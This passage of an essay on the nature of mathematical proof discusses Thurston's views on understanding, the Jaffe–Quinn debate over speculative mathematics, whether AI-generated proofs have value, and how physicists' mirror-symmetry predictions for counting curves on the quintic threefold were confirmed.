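The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer wanted to reform mathematics by rejecting some of its usual methods of proof. He ended up adding a new branch, which mathematicians can take up or leave as they choose.

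According to Azzouni, the uniformity could have failed. He thinks that if the ancients had discovered non-Euclidean geometry and found that it described their surroundings better, they would have declared Euclid's axioms wrong and replaced them. Non-Euclidean geometry was in fact discovered late enough for mathematicians to keep both. The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that mathematicians had split over method, in the disputes about the calculus and about Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets. Azzouni answered that when people disagree only about which concepts to allow, they can later combine their results, as happened with the calculus. Disputes about rules of proof last longer, but the rival approaches eventually became separate branches.

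Azzouni's claim concerns what follows from a given definition, so it is consistent with Lakatos's example of polyhedra, where the meaning of the word changed but nobody disputed the count for the picture frame. Azzouni's account also weakens Gardner's argument. Azzouni does not believe that mathematical objects exist, so if he is even roughly right, agreement across cultures does not prove realism. That agreement does not support a simple constructivism either, because the social pressures that produce conformity elsewhere seem too weak to produce this much of it.

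### What does acceptance amount to on either view?

Everyone in this dispute can deny that a community's opinion about a theorem makes it true. Realists think the facts exist before anyone has an opinion about them. Hersh thinks the rules imply theorems that nobody has noticed, and Ernest thinks a formal derivation is correct whatever anyone hopes. Even for Bloor, correctness comes from how people are trained to apply rules, not from a vote on a particular theorem such as Grunwald's.

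Acceptance also remains evidence that a theorem is true. A constructivist who thinks a theorem is true when it follows from the community's rules needs readers, referees and users as much as a Platonist does to find out whether it is true. How strong this evidence is depends on how they reached agreement, not on which view of truth is right. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, also writing in Hersh's collection, observes that a colleague who believes in Platonic objects behaves just like one who thinks they are fictitious.

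Both sides can also agree that people choose which axioms and definitions to work with, although some realists add that people can choose wrongly. The axiom of choice, for example, allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. According to Gowers, mathematicians welcome it when it makes infinite collections behave like finite ones, and apologise for it when it produces something bizarre.

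Both sides also need someone to judge whether a formal statement captures the intended meaning. Ernest thinks people can only do this case by case, and a Platonist has to do it that way too.

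## What is lost when a proof is correct but few people understand it?

Realists and constructivists both expect a proof to establish that a theorem is true. Thurston thought mathematicians also needed to gain understanding from one another's work. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* he describes how most researchers left a subject within a few years, although he had contributed correct and important theorems to it. He wrote the essay partly in self-defence, after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised him for claiming a major theorem without publishing a full proof.

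### Thurston's question

Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. Starting with how they prove theorems, he thought, would assume that everyone shares one settled practice of proof and that progress consists of proving things. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a huge computation, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston believed that few of them doubted the result, but that they wanted to understand why it was true. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they have no use for the list.

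There are many ways to understand a mathematical idea. Thurston's example is the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. Here are some of the ways he lists to think about it, applied in this report to the function x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6.

- **Rule:** the derivative of xⁿ is nxⁿ⁻¹, so x² has derivative 2x, which is 6 when x is 3.
- **Slope:** the line that touches the graph at x = 3 rises 6 units for each unit across.
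- **Speed:** something that has travelled t² metres after t seconds is moving at 6 metres per second when t is 3.
- **Approximation:** (3 + h)² = 9 + 6h + h², and when h is small the best linear approximation is 9 + 6h.
- **Microscope:** under enough magnification, the graph near x = 3 looks like a straight line.
- **Logic:** for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the ratio ((3 + h)² − 9)/h is within ε of 6 whenever 0 < |h| < δ. The ratio equals 6 + h, so δ = ε will do.

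These ways of thinking of the derivative all give 6, but they are useful for different things. A function of two variables has no single slope, but it can still have a best linear approximation. When x = 3 + h and y = 2 + k, with h and k small, the product xy is 6 + 2h + 3k plus a tiny term hk. A student who already thinks of derivatives as approximations has little new to learn here, unlike one who thinks only of slopes. Thurston says that such differences begin to disappear once people translate their ideas into precise definitions. He also gives a 37th way to think of the derivative, in the language of advanced geometry, and remarks that "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation".

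Thurston thinks conversation conveys these ways of thinking much better than print. Within a specialty, one mathematician can often explain a new proof to another in a few minutes. Explaining it to a roomful of specialists takes an hour, and reading the 15- or 20-page paper takes them hours or days. In conversation people draw, gesture and stop each other at the hard parts, whereas an author has to translate ideas into symbols for the reader to translate back. Even a talk may fail when the listeners are outside the specialty. Thurston suspects that much of the audience at an average general lecture is lost within five minutes.

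As a graduate student at Berkeley, he learned that specialists know a great deal they have never written down. They relied on some results that had no written proof, and they knew that certain published theorems were false. This made him suspicious, but when he asked about a result, people could explain it or tell him where to look. He concluded that mathematical knowledge is mainly in the minds of a community, with documents as support, and that proofs are reliable mostly because people think critically about the ideas in them. He wanted authors to write more clearly so that weaknesses would be easier to see, and he was not asking for lower standards.

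One of his examples was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote that experts quickly came to believe it because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The version they believed had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. The experts had judged the approach well, but it took detailed checking to find the gap.

### Foliations

A foliation divides a space completely into thin layers that never cross, like the pages of a closed book. According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos's *W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics* (2019), Thurston described a foliation at the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians as a manifold made out of striped fabric, with infinitely thin stripes and no space between them. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary space of some dimension up close. The surface of a ball, for example, is a two-dimensional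 manifold.

Any pattern of stripes on the surface of a ball has a flaw somewhere. Lines of latitude, for example, shrink to points at the poles. But circles around the tube stripe the surface of a ring perfectly. Euler's count, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces, is 2 for a ball and 0 for a ring. Mathematicians extend this count to higher dimensions and call it the Euler characteristic. In 1976 Thurston published a proof that every closed manifold (one that is finite and has no edge) with Euler characteristic zero has a foliation whose layers, called leaves, have one dimension fewer than the manifold. Since the condition is also necessary, this settled which closed manifolds have such foliations.

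Before Thurston, mathematicians had found examples of foliations one at a time. In 1935 Heinz Hopf asked whether the three-dimensional sphere had a foliation, and Georges Reeb described one in his 1948 thesis. In 1971 Claude Godbillon and Jacques Vey discovered a quantity computed from a foliation, and at first nobody knew whether it could be nonzero. Robert Roussarie soon found a foliation with a nonzero value, and Thurston then proved that the quantity can take every real value. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos say that he solved all the major open problems about foliations between about 1970 and 1975. The subject was so popular in 1972 that the organisers of a meeting in a Swiss village nearly turned people away, and the school where they met ran short of chairs.

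Within a couple of years, people began to leave the study of foliations, though nobody was disputing Thurston's theorems. Mathematicians told him they were giving or receiving advice to stay away from the field because he was "cleaning it out". Some said, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped choosing the subject, and Thurston himself turned to other things.

Thurston denied that the questions had run out. He blamed his papers, which recorded conclusions he had reached after long thought and assumed a background that few readers had, because the subject was so young. His remark that the Godbillon–Vey invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation, for example, mystified most readers. His colleagues also wanted to understand the subject for themselves, rather than be given answers as he had supposed. And they wanted some theorems left to prove, because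 mathematicians get jobs and prizes for proving them.

Outside evidence supports the complaint about Thurston's writing. Ohshika and Papadopoulos (2020), in *A Glimpse into Thurston's Work*, recount that he submitted his doctoral thesis on foliations to a leading journal, whose referee asked for more explanation. He withdrew the paper and never published it. André Haefliger, another specialist in foliations, recalled that Thurston was busy proving more theorems.

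By 1994 Thurston thought that few mathematicians understood anything close to what specialists had known about foliations in the 1970s. He held that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about its ideas, so by his account the field had lost some reliability as well as enthusiasm. The papers were still in libraries, but many of the people who could have found gaps in the published arguments, or filled them, no longer worked on the subject.

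### Hyperbolic geometry

In the mid-1970s Thurston proposed what is now called the geometrization conjecture, that any three-dimensional manifold can be cut in a standard way into pieces that each have one of eight kinds of geometry. The kind that mattered most to him was hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. A few years later he proved the conjecture for Haken manifolds, which can be cut into simple pieces along certain surfaces. Most topologists at the time regarded hyperbolic geometry as an obscure side branch, so hardly anyone had the background to follow the proof.

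This time Thurston put most of his effort into supplying the background. He wrote notes for his graduate course and posted them every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers around the world held seminars on them. They typically told him that the notes were beautiful, but that their seminar had spent three weeks on the details of one section. At Orsay, near Paris, the topologists photocopied and bound each chapter and left copies in an office where visiting mathematicians had to sign papers.

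Thurston found at a 1980 summer workshop at Bowdoin College that he could explain parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts, who study functions and limits, needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the reverse was true. He deliberately held back from quickly publishing proofs of everything he could prove, which left other people room to earn credit, and some of them found their own proofs of the theorem about Haken manifolds. By 1994 many mathematicians had a working knowledge of the subject. In 2012, the year he died, he said he was satisfied that many people had picked up his ways of thinking and proved theorems he had "once tried and failed to prove".

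As *Wittgenstein and Thurston on Understanding* (2006) interprets him, Thurston agreed with Jaffe and Quinn that leading mathematicians have responsibilities to their field, but held that these go well beyond rigour. He thought they must also help others understand the advances they have made.

### How good is the evidence?

Most of this story comes from Thurston, who was explaining his own career to critics. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos confirm that the foliation group at Orsay disappeared and that the field stagnated. But they link the group's disappearance to Thurston's having solved the major problems, which is close to the explanation he rejected.

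Thurston's explanation does, however, match what he wrote at the time. In the introduction to the 1976 paper, he called for further work, said his method made the foliations hard to picture, and recommended the more geometrical methods of his predecessors. Later results also support his view that good questions remained. David Gabai proved several of his conjectures about foliations of three-dimensional manifolds, and Gaël Meigniez showed that every closed, connected manifold with Euler characteristic zero and at least four dimensions has a foliation in which every leaf passes arbitrarily close to every point. Other people have made parts of Thurston's work easier to learn. Danny Calegari and Nathan Dunfield gave a new proof of a later theorem of his, about foliations in which a single closed curve crosses every leaf, and Calegari's book on foliations explains several of his earlier results.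 All this came too late for students in the 1970s, and it does not show whether clearer papers would have kept them in the field.

The two episodes also differed in what remained to be proved, as well as in how Thurston wrote. He had answered the biggest questions about foliations, but in three-dimensional geometry he had just posed a big one. His conjecture, which included the Poincaré conjecture as a special case, remained open until Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002. Many people might well have taken up three-dimensional geometry even if the notes had been worse.

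Jaffe and Quinn remembered the second episode differently. Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, quote their claim that, for many investigators, Thurston's unpublished proof "became a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Some of what Thurston reports fits this. Few people worked through the harder sections of his notes until much later, and he got almost no response to the papers that contained substantial parts of the proof. A seminar at Orsay in 1976–77 studied his notes on surfaces but could not fully work out one step until he joined some of its members in Switzerland in 1978. There is good evidence that mathematicians need more than a list of theorems, but much weaker evidence on how far Thurston's change of method explains why one subject grew and the other shrank.

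Other writers have often used the essay less carefully. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, count more than 900 citations across its four editions and complain that people quote it as a neutral description of how all mathematicians work. Education researchers interested mainly in school mathematics quote it, although pupils study mathematics validated long ago, whereas Thurston was concerned with new research that nobody else was yet equipped to check. He also warned that other fields might differ from his. Aberdein and Ashton retell the foliations story from his essay, and Harriss and Stange admit to the habit of telling the history of mathematics through a few famous names.

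Hanna and Larvor also describe an experiment that bears on Thurston's belief that mathematicians are good at spotting flaws. Matthew Inglis and his colleagues showed 109 mathematicians a short calculus proof. Eighty judged it invalid, for three different reasons, and 29 judged it valid. The participants worked alone and perhaps quickly, so the result does not refute a claim about communities that discuss proofs, but it does suggest that the discussion is necessary.

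Thurston wrote that formal proofs were "for the present" out of reach and that mathematicians had good human processes for checking validity. Hanna and Larvor reply that this is no longer true, if it ever was. They cite Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Few people apart from his students and associates understand his argument. The example counts against Thurston's confidence in those processes, but it supports his explanation of how they work, since mathematicians cannot judge a proof until enough of them have learned its ideas.

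### Is an unread proof worth anything?

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (February 2026), the philosopher of science James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson take Thurston's view further. By a proof's "epistemic value" they mean its fitness for the jobs that proofs do in mathematics, and they count a proof as formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal proof. They argue that a proof can have either property without the other.

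Formal correctness is not enough to make a proof valuable, because a correct proof may establish something that interests nobody or fail to help anyone understand why the theorem holds. It is not necessary either, because mistakes can be extremely fruitful. Henri Poincaré once claimed that a simple test was enough to recognise the three-dimensional sphere. He then found a different space that passed the test, and this led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an incorrect proof justifies nothing by itself, but they see the value in the whole process of trying, criticising and repairing.

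They welcome computers that help to prove theorems mathematicians already care about, as long as people can understand the result. They object to leaving the whole process to AI, even if the system learned to predict which theorems mathematicians would find interesting, because it would be choosing and proving them for the wrong reasons. An anonymous reviewer suggested that a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture must be worth more than the work of a lone genius who never shares it. They answered that even a perfectly sound AI proof has "no value at all" except to the extent that it stimulates the kind of engagement that other people's mathematics does. Presumably the same holds for a human proof that nobody reads.

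Thurston's theorem about Haken manifolds makes a good test, because mathematicians used it as a black box, meaning that they relied on the result without learning the proof. Thurston says they began to quote it very quickly, trusting him, the existing documents and the experts he had talked to. Suppose that an AI system had supplied the proof instead, that a proof checker had accepted it, and that nobody could follow it. A topologist might still prove, by an argument everyone understands, that any manifold M with a geometric decomposition (a cutting into geometric pieces) has some property P. She would then know that

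$$M \text{ is Haken}\;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ has a geometric decomposition}\;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ has property } P.$$

The first arrow is the only one she doesn't understand, and she has learned something new about every Haken manifold. If the AI's proof were wrong, her conclusion might be false, so the proof's correctness matters to her even though she never reads it.

Weatherall and Wolfson concede that knowing whether a theorem is true can help people prove others. But they also say that a proof no human can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians do. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the unread proof is the topologist's only reason for believing the first arrow. They could reply that she is engaging with the AI's work by using its result. That would preserve their claim, but the claim would no longer require anyone to understand the proof, and it would exclude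 only theorems that nobody uses.

Thurston suggested a way to work around a proof that people had not learned. He advised them to begin with "Let M be a manifold that admits a geometric decomposition" and not mention Haken manifolds. This gave them a more general theorem, which covered every closed three-dimensional manifold once Perelman proved that all of them admit such a decomposition. Their arguments did not have to change, although the reason for believing that the decomposition exists was now Perelman's proof.

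The philosopher Yehuda Rav, whom Weatherall and Wolfson discuss, saw a danger in having too many answers of this kind. He thought an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true would ruin mathematics, because people invent their concepts and methods while looking for proofs. The exodus from foliations is probably the nearest real case, since answers arrived there faster than most people could absorb them. The Haken theorem did not have this effect, but by the time many people were using it, Thurston had spent years teaching the ideas behind it. Without that teaching, the theorem would have been of little use even as a black box. Thurston recalled that it took topologists a while just to understand what the geometrization conjecture meant and why it was relevant to them.

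## Should results be believed before they are proved?

Topologists began to quote Thurston's theorem about Haken manifolds although nobody had published a full proof of it. In July 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn argued in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* that this sort of habit was dangerous. They were responding to string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. String theorists were announcing striking mathematical results by methods that nobody could make rigorous, and some very senior mathematicians were recommending the style to others.

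### The case for labels

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical Mathematics*, divide mathematical work into two stages. People first form intuitions, make conjectures and sketch reasons for them, then correct the conjectures and prove them. They call the speculative first stage "theoretical mathematics", by analogy with theoretical physics. They compare proof to experiment, because proving exposes wrong ideas and often turns up unexpected facts.

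Since about 1900, physics has been divided between theorists, who speculate, and experimenters, who test the speculations and get a large share of the credit. String theorists had no experimenters, because much of their theory concerns energies that no laboratory can reach. According to Jaffe and Quinn, mathematicians had taken over the experimenters' role. Parts of mathematics were therefore already dividing as physics had, but without the customs that make the division work.

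Jaffe and Quinn give several cautionary examples. They say Poincaré's 1895 paper on topology claimed too much without proving enough, and the subject took fifteen or twenty years to get going. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. In 1954 Andrei Kolmogorov announced that certain regular motions in mechanics survive a small disturbance. His outline touched on the main ideas, but most people could not reconstruct a proof from it. Vladimir Arnold gave a complete proof in 1959, and Jürgen Moser gave another in 1962.

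Jaffe had been involved in one such case himself. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced that phase transitions, abrupt changes like the freezing of water, occur in quantum field theory. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe, James Glimm and Thomas Spencer returned to the problem and eventually proved the result in two ways. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

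Jaffe and Quinn see four dangers in speculation. It goes astray if nobody checks it, other people cannot tell which parts are safe to build on, and students copy a style that suits only those with long training in proof. The fourth danger, their most original point, is that gaps stay open for years because people get little credit for filling them. Someone who verifies "a conjecture of X" is credited with proving a theorem, but someone who fills in the details of "a theorem of X" is seen as having done a chore, even if the work is the same.

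They do not object to speculation that everyone recognises as speculation. André Weil's conjectures, for instance, set a goal for algebraic geometers, who celebrated when Alexander Grothendieck and Pierre Deligne reached it. Their proposals try to make other speculation work in the same way:

- Authors should say when their work is speculative, and a major share of the credit for the final result should go to whoever proves it.
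- In speculative work, "conjecture" should replace "theorem", "predict" should replace "show", and "supporting argument" should replace "proof". Ideally the title should carry a warning too, so that it appears wherever somebody cites the paper.
- Journals should not publish research announcements, which are short notices of new results, except as summaries of full papers that a journal has already accepted.

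With these safeguards, they would let any mathematics journal consider papers with incomplete proofs, which is more liberal than the usual practice. Their historical evidence is weaker than their reasoning about credit, because they mostly compare famous labelled successes with famous unlabelled failures. Weil's conjectures were unusually precise as well as clearly labelled, and precision may have mattered more.

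### Fifteen replies and a rejoinder

Richard Palais writes in *Editor's Column* that he invited replies from the people Jaffe and Quinn had named and from others with known opinions. He warns that this favoured dissent and that readers should not treat the replies as a referendum. Thurston answered in a separate essay, and fifteen others wrote shorter pieces.

Almost nobody opposed labelling which results are rigorous and which are heuristic, meaning that they rest on plausible but incomplete reasoning. Michael Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed that the distinction is important, and Glimm said that applied mathematicians already made it. René Thom, one of the cautionary examples, called labels an excellent idea, but the ones he proposed were a cradle for live mathematics and a tombstone for papers that claim full rigour.

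The historian Jeremy Gray objected that the scheme's labels help only if the author knows that the proof is incomplete. As far as he knew, everyone in the cautionary tales had tried to present correct statements. Poincaré once made a major mistake in a prize essay on celestial mechanics, which the judges, Karl Weierstrass and Charles Hermite, missed and Poincaré caught himself. The earlier cases of Grunwald and Kempe support Gray's objection, since both men would have labelled their arguments as proofs.

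The physicist Albert Schwarz thought the word "conjecture" covered too much. In 1987 he guessed that quantum field theory could explain a knot invariant that Vaughan Jones had discovered, a quantity that stays the same however one bends the knot. A year later Edward Witten gave a detailed heuristic argument for this and went much further. Under Jaffe and Quinn's rules, both claims would be conjectures. Schwarz wanted to keep that word for claims that rest on analogy or examples, and to use others, such as "fact", for claims that the author considers reliable but has not proved rigorously.

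He also doubted that anyone could decide in advance how to divide the credit. In some fields the rigorous proof is a hundred times harder than the heuristic argument, and in others a careful student could supply it. Atiyah gave the example of W. V. D. Hodge, whose proof of a central theorem in geometry was faulty. Better analysts repaired it, but mathematicians still give Hodge the credit because they value his idea more than the repair.

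Others disliked the division of labour itself. Christopher Zeeman said that the best mathematicians had always both made conjectures and proved theorems, and Armand Borel rejected any split of mathematics into a part with proofs and a part without. Gray added that people who discover important mathematics now try as hard as they can to prove it. If they could publish it as speculation, he argued, they might stop early, although nobody is more likely than they are to find the proof.

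Saunders Mac Lane thought that Jaffe and Quinn had conceded too much to speculation. He recalled comparing working methods with Atiyah in Riyadh in 1982. Mac Lane began with definitions and calculated, while Atiyah guessed his way through a vague situation and reached definitions only at the end, but both expected to finish with theorems and proofs. Mac Lane also rejected the comparison with experiment, because experiments depend on instruments and people may even fudge them, whereas a proof that there are infinitely many primes remains valid.

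Several replies to Jaffe and Quinn's article were more about freedom than truth. Atiyah found the article "too authoritarian". Benoit Mandelbrot accused them of proposing a police state, and pointed to Paul Lévy, whose incomplete proofs had kept other mathematicians busy for years while his colleagues prevented him from teaching probability. Karen Uhlenbeck remembered learning as an undergraduate to look down on physicists' mathematics, and she thought narrowness was a greater danger to students than speculation. The physicist Daniel Friedan asked for evidence that mathematics was suffering.

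Some of the historical evidence looked weaker after the replies. Morris Hirsch argued that Poincaré had been as rigorous as he could, and had admitted and repaired his errors within a year of Poul Heegaard's pointing them out. David Ruelle passed on a report that Kolmogorov had, in one case, given lectures that amounted to a full proof. But Thom confirmed the account of his own career, writing that he had given way to his natural tendencies after winning the Fields Medal in 1958, with eventually disastrous results. Borel, too, agreed that the lack of solid foundations had harmed Italian geometry. Witten, who did not discuss labels, objected to the picture of string theory as cut off from reality, arguing that it predicts gravity. He described the new mathematics as a by-product of the search for the theory's central ideas.

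In *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn report that most of the reaction they had received was favourable, but that few of those who replied had suffered from the problems the article describes. Powerful mathematicians can sort good claims from bad for themselves, they say, but most people rely on the literature, especially if they work far from the main centres or read it a generation later. That is a good reason not to take the word of eminent people that no harm is being done, but it is not the evidence that Friedan asked for.

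Jaffe and Quinn also answered Thurston, who had argued that mathematicians get most of their understanding from one another rather than from papers. They thought he was describing the understanding that a teacher hopes to give students. People who want to use a technique, they argued, need the details, and papers are "the whetstones which give the final edge to mastery". Thurston had used Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Jaffe and Quinn replied in December 1993 that its details were still inconclusive, and that the experts themselves had said only the details could settle the matter. The proof did still have a gap, so anyone who used the theorem that winter was relying on a conjecture.

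Quinn later argued in *Cultural adaptation in mathematics and physics* that the two subjects need different ethical standards because they study different things.

### Curves on a quintic

Atiyah and Schwarz both mentioned mirror symmetry, an idea from string theory that had produced formulas for counting curves. It is a good test of Jaffe and Quinn's argument, because mathematicians believed its predictions several years before anyone proved them.

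The curves lie on a shape called a quintic threefold. "Quintic" means that an equation of degree 5 describes the shape, and one example is

$$x_1^5+x_2^5+x_3^5+x_4^5+x_5^5=0.$$

Only the ratios between the five unknowns matter, so doubling all of them gives the same point. That leaves four free quantities, and the equation reduces them to three, so the shape is called a threefold. The unknowns are complex numbers, each described by two real numbers, so the threefold has six dimensions in the ordinary sense.

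A rational curve is one that can be traced by making each coordinate a polynomial in a single parameter t. If the polynomials have degree 1, the curve is a line. Degree 2 gives conics, such as circles and ellipses, and degree 3 gives cubics. To see how many rational curves of degree d to expect on a quintic, one can count the unknowns. Five polynomials of degree d have 5(d + 1) coefficients between them. Putting them into the equation of the quintic produces a polynomial of degree 5d, and the curve lies on the quintic only if all 5d + 1 of its coefficients are zero. The difference is

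$$5(d+1)-(5d+1)=4.$$

But there are also exactly four ways to change the coefficients without changing the curve. One is to multiply all the polynomials by the same number, and the other three come from changing the parameter t. That leaves no freedom, so one expects a finite number of curves in every degree.

This is only an expectation. The quintic above contains infinitely many lines, because all points of the form (u, −u, av, bv, cv) lie on it whenever a⁵ + b⁵ + c⁵ = 0. Mathematicians therefore count curves on a general quintic, one whose coefficients satisfy no special relations. Even there, finiteness is hard to prove. *Mathematical Aspects of Mirror Symmetry*, a set of lectures by David Morrison, cites a 1996 paper by Trygve Johnsen and Steven Kleiman that proved it for degrees up to 9.

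In the nineteenth century, Hermann Schubert calculated by two different methods that a general quintic contains 2,875 lines. In the 1980s, Sheldon Katz found that it also contains 609,250 conics. Nobody had counted the cubics when the physicists published their prediction.

### The physicists' series

In string theory, spacetime has ten dimensions, six of which are curled up too small to see in a shape called a Calabi–Yau manifold. Physicists noticed that two quite different Calabi–Yau manifolds might produce the same physics. For example, the quintic threefold has one parameter for its size and 101 for its shape, and its "mirror" has these numbers swapped. Philip Candelas, one of the physicists, later called the original argument for such pairs weak. But two of his students constructed thousands of Calabi–Yau manifolds, and when they plotted the numbers of size and shape parameters, the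 plot looked symmetrical.

Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes used the idea in 1991 to calculate a quantity called the Yukawa coupling, which affects how particles interact. On the quintic the calculation is hard, because every rational curve contributes a correction. On the mirror there are no corrections, so the physicists calculated the coupling there by ordinary means and translated the answer back. Morrison, in *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, a guide for mathematicians, gives the start of the result:

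$$\kappa = 5+2875\,q+4{,}876{,}875\,q^2+\cdots$$

The physicists proposed that this series encodes the number nₖ of rational curves of each degree k:

$$\kappa = 5+\sum_{k\ge 1} n_k\,k^3\,\frac{q^k}{1-q^k}.$$

The factor k³ appears because the coupling involves three flat slices through the space, and a curve of degree k meets each slice k times. The fraction equals qᵏ + q²ᵏ + q³ᵏ + …, so each curve counts again for every number of times a string can wrap around it. Written out, the formula becomes

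$$\kappa = 5+n_1q+(n_1+8n_2)\,q^2+(n_1+27n_3)\,q^3+\cdots$$

The coefficient of q is 2,875, which is Schubert's number of lines. The coefficient of q² has to include each line once more, so

$$2875+8n_2=4{,}876{,}875,\qquad n_2=\frac{4{,}874{,}000}{8}=609{,}250,$$

and that is Katz's number of conics. The coefficient of q³ is 8,564,575,000. Subtracting 2,875 and dividing by 27 gives 317,206,375 cubics.

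Morrison explains that the physicists had only a rough derivation of this formula, and that it depended on an assumption. Candelas and his colleagues admitted this and said their best evidence for the assumption was the divisibility of the coefficients, rather than the two matches. After the subtraction, the coefficient of q² must be divisible by 8, that of q³ by 27, and in general that of qᵏ by k³. They had worked out at least ten coefficients, and every nₖ was a whole number. If the coefficients were random whole numbers, the chance of passing all the tests up to k = 10 would be 1 in (10!)³, or about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁹.

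So luck is not a serious explanation. But the coefficients come from a highly structured function, which might produce whole numbers for reasons unrelated to curves, and Morrison knew of no proof even that the coefficients were whole. The match with the numbers of lines and conics connects the series to geometry, but mathematicians already knew both numbers, and people can choose an assumption to fit what they already know. The number of cubics was a better test because nobody knew it yet.

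Morrison called one section of his guide "Mirror moonshine?" He took "moonshine" from John Conway and Simon Norton, who had used it for an unexplained match between numbers from two unrelated parts of mathematics.

### Physics wins

Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, were already counting the cubics by algebraic geometry. The calculation was so long that they needed several computers, and their answer was very different from the physicists'.

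Candelas and de la Ossa described the quarrel in an interview published by SMRI (2024), a mathematical research institute in Sydney. Candelas says the community divided. Algebraic geometers supported the two Norwegians because they knew them as good mathematicians and understood their method in principle. Physicists told people to read the paper on the quintic and see how the answer came out. Relations between the fields were already awkward. Some mathematicians would talk to Candelas only with the office door closed, because they did not want colleagues to see them with a physicist.

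The error was an elementary mistake in one of Ellingsrud and Strømme's original computer programs. After they corrected it, they also got 317,206,375. De la Ossa remembers learning this from an email by the geometer Herb Clemens, and Candelas remembers the whole message as "Physics wins."

Candelas thinks the dispute lasted a year, but it may have been shorter. Morrison's guide, dated July 1991, mentions "difficulties" with the cubics, and the copy that Morrison posted online in February 1992 adds "Not any more!!"

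The two Norwegians presumably looked hard for a bug because they had a rival number. This could be a reason for suspicion, since people who stop looking for mistakes once they get the expected answer can talk themselves into a false agreement. But the expected answer had nine digits, and it is hard to see how a wrong program could produce it by accident. The two methods also had almost nothing in common, so a shared mistake was unlikely.

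Unlike the dispute over a homotopy group that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, this one needed no third calculation, because the side that was wrong found its own error. Both disputes show that understanding a method in principle is little help to experts when the work is a long calculation. Hirsch made a similar point in his reply to Jaffe and Quinn when he asked how often anybody proves that the program behind a computer-assisted proof is correct.

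### Belief before proof

The cubics changed many minds, and other matches followed. Katz, in *Rational curves on Calabi-Yau manifolds*, starts with three verified predictions, for the lines, conics and cubics, and finishes with 65. For example, physicists had predicted 7,884 lines on one Calabi–Yau threefold and 29,504 on another, and he confirmed both. He reports two further matches with calculations that predate the predictions, and so could not have been adjusted to fit them. Anatoly Libgober had counted lines on some related threefolds twenty years earlier, and Strømme and Duco van Straten had counted conics on them in 1990 without publishing the result.

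Katz did not claim that this was a proof. The physicists' method relied on path integrals, sums over every possible motion of a string, which had no rigorous foundation. He also saw no prospect of calculating most of the predicted numbers by algebraic geometry. All the new checks concerned lines and conics, and a pattern that holds in low degrees can fail in higher ones. Grunwald's theorem, for example, has no exceptions for n from 2 to 7 but fails at n = 8.

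By 1994 Schwarz thought it almost impossible to doubt the conjectures. But he added that neither physicists nor mathematicians were satisfied, because they wanted to know why the numbers agreed. He compared their position to that of Gauss, who noticed that the length of a certain curve seemed to match a kind of average. The calculation starts with 1 and √2 and repeatedly replaces the two numbers with their ordinary average and the square root of their product. Both numbers quickly approach 1.198140. Dividing 2π by that gives 5.244115, the length of a figure-of-eight curve called the lemniscate. Gauss found a proof rather than just checking more digits, and it revealed properties of elliptic functions that Schwarz considers far more interesting than the match.

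The proofs for the quintic came in the second half of the 1990s, first from Alexander Givental and then from Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau. They built on a method of Maxim Kontsevich's that uses symmetry. A rotation of a ball leaves two points of its surface fixed, and Euler's count for that surface is also 2, because many such totals can be calculated from the fixed points alone. The space around the quintic also has rotations, and Kontsevich reduced the count of curves to a sum over those that the rotations leave in place. His method gave the count for one degree at a time, whereas the later proofs covered every degree at once. People went on checking individual predictions by other means, as a doctoral student at Kaiserslautern did in *Rational Curves on Calabi-Yau Threefolds* (2014).

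By then the meaning of the numbers had changed. Katz had noticed that one of the other threefolds in his paper contains infinitely many conics, so they could not be counted in the ordinary way, although the methods from physics still gave a number. In response, mathematicians defined a count that also makes sense in such cases. *Mirror symmetry* (2015) calls nₖ the "virtual number" of curves of degree k, and the theorem is about these virtual numbers. The conjecture therefore became precise partly in the way Lakatos described, as awkward cases forced people to say what they were counting.

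None of these proofs uses string theory. They show that the physicists' formula was right, but they do not make path integrals rigorous and are no evidence that the world is made of strings. In *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, the philosopher Dean Rickles (2010) defends a bolder inference, which he thinks many string theorists make, that string theory is on the right track because its run of correct mathematical predictions would otherwise be a miracle. He admits that the objections are serious and that avoiding them requires demanding philosophical commitments. One obvious objection is that the number of conics would be 609,250 in any universe, so the match cannot distinguish a world with strings from a world without them.

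### Did the physicists follow the rules?

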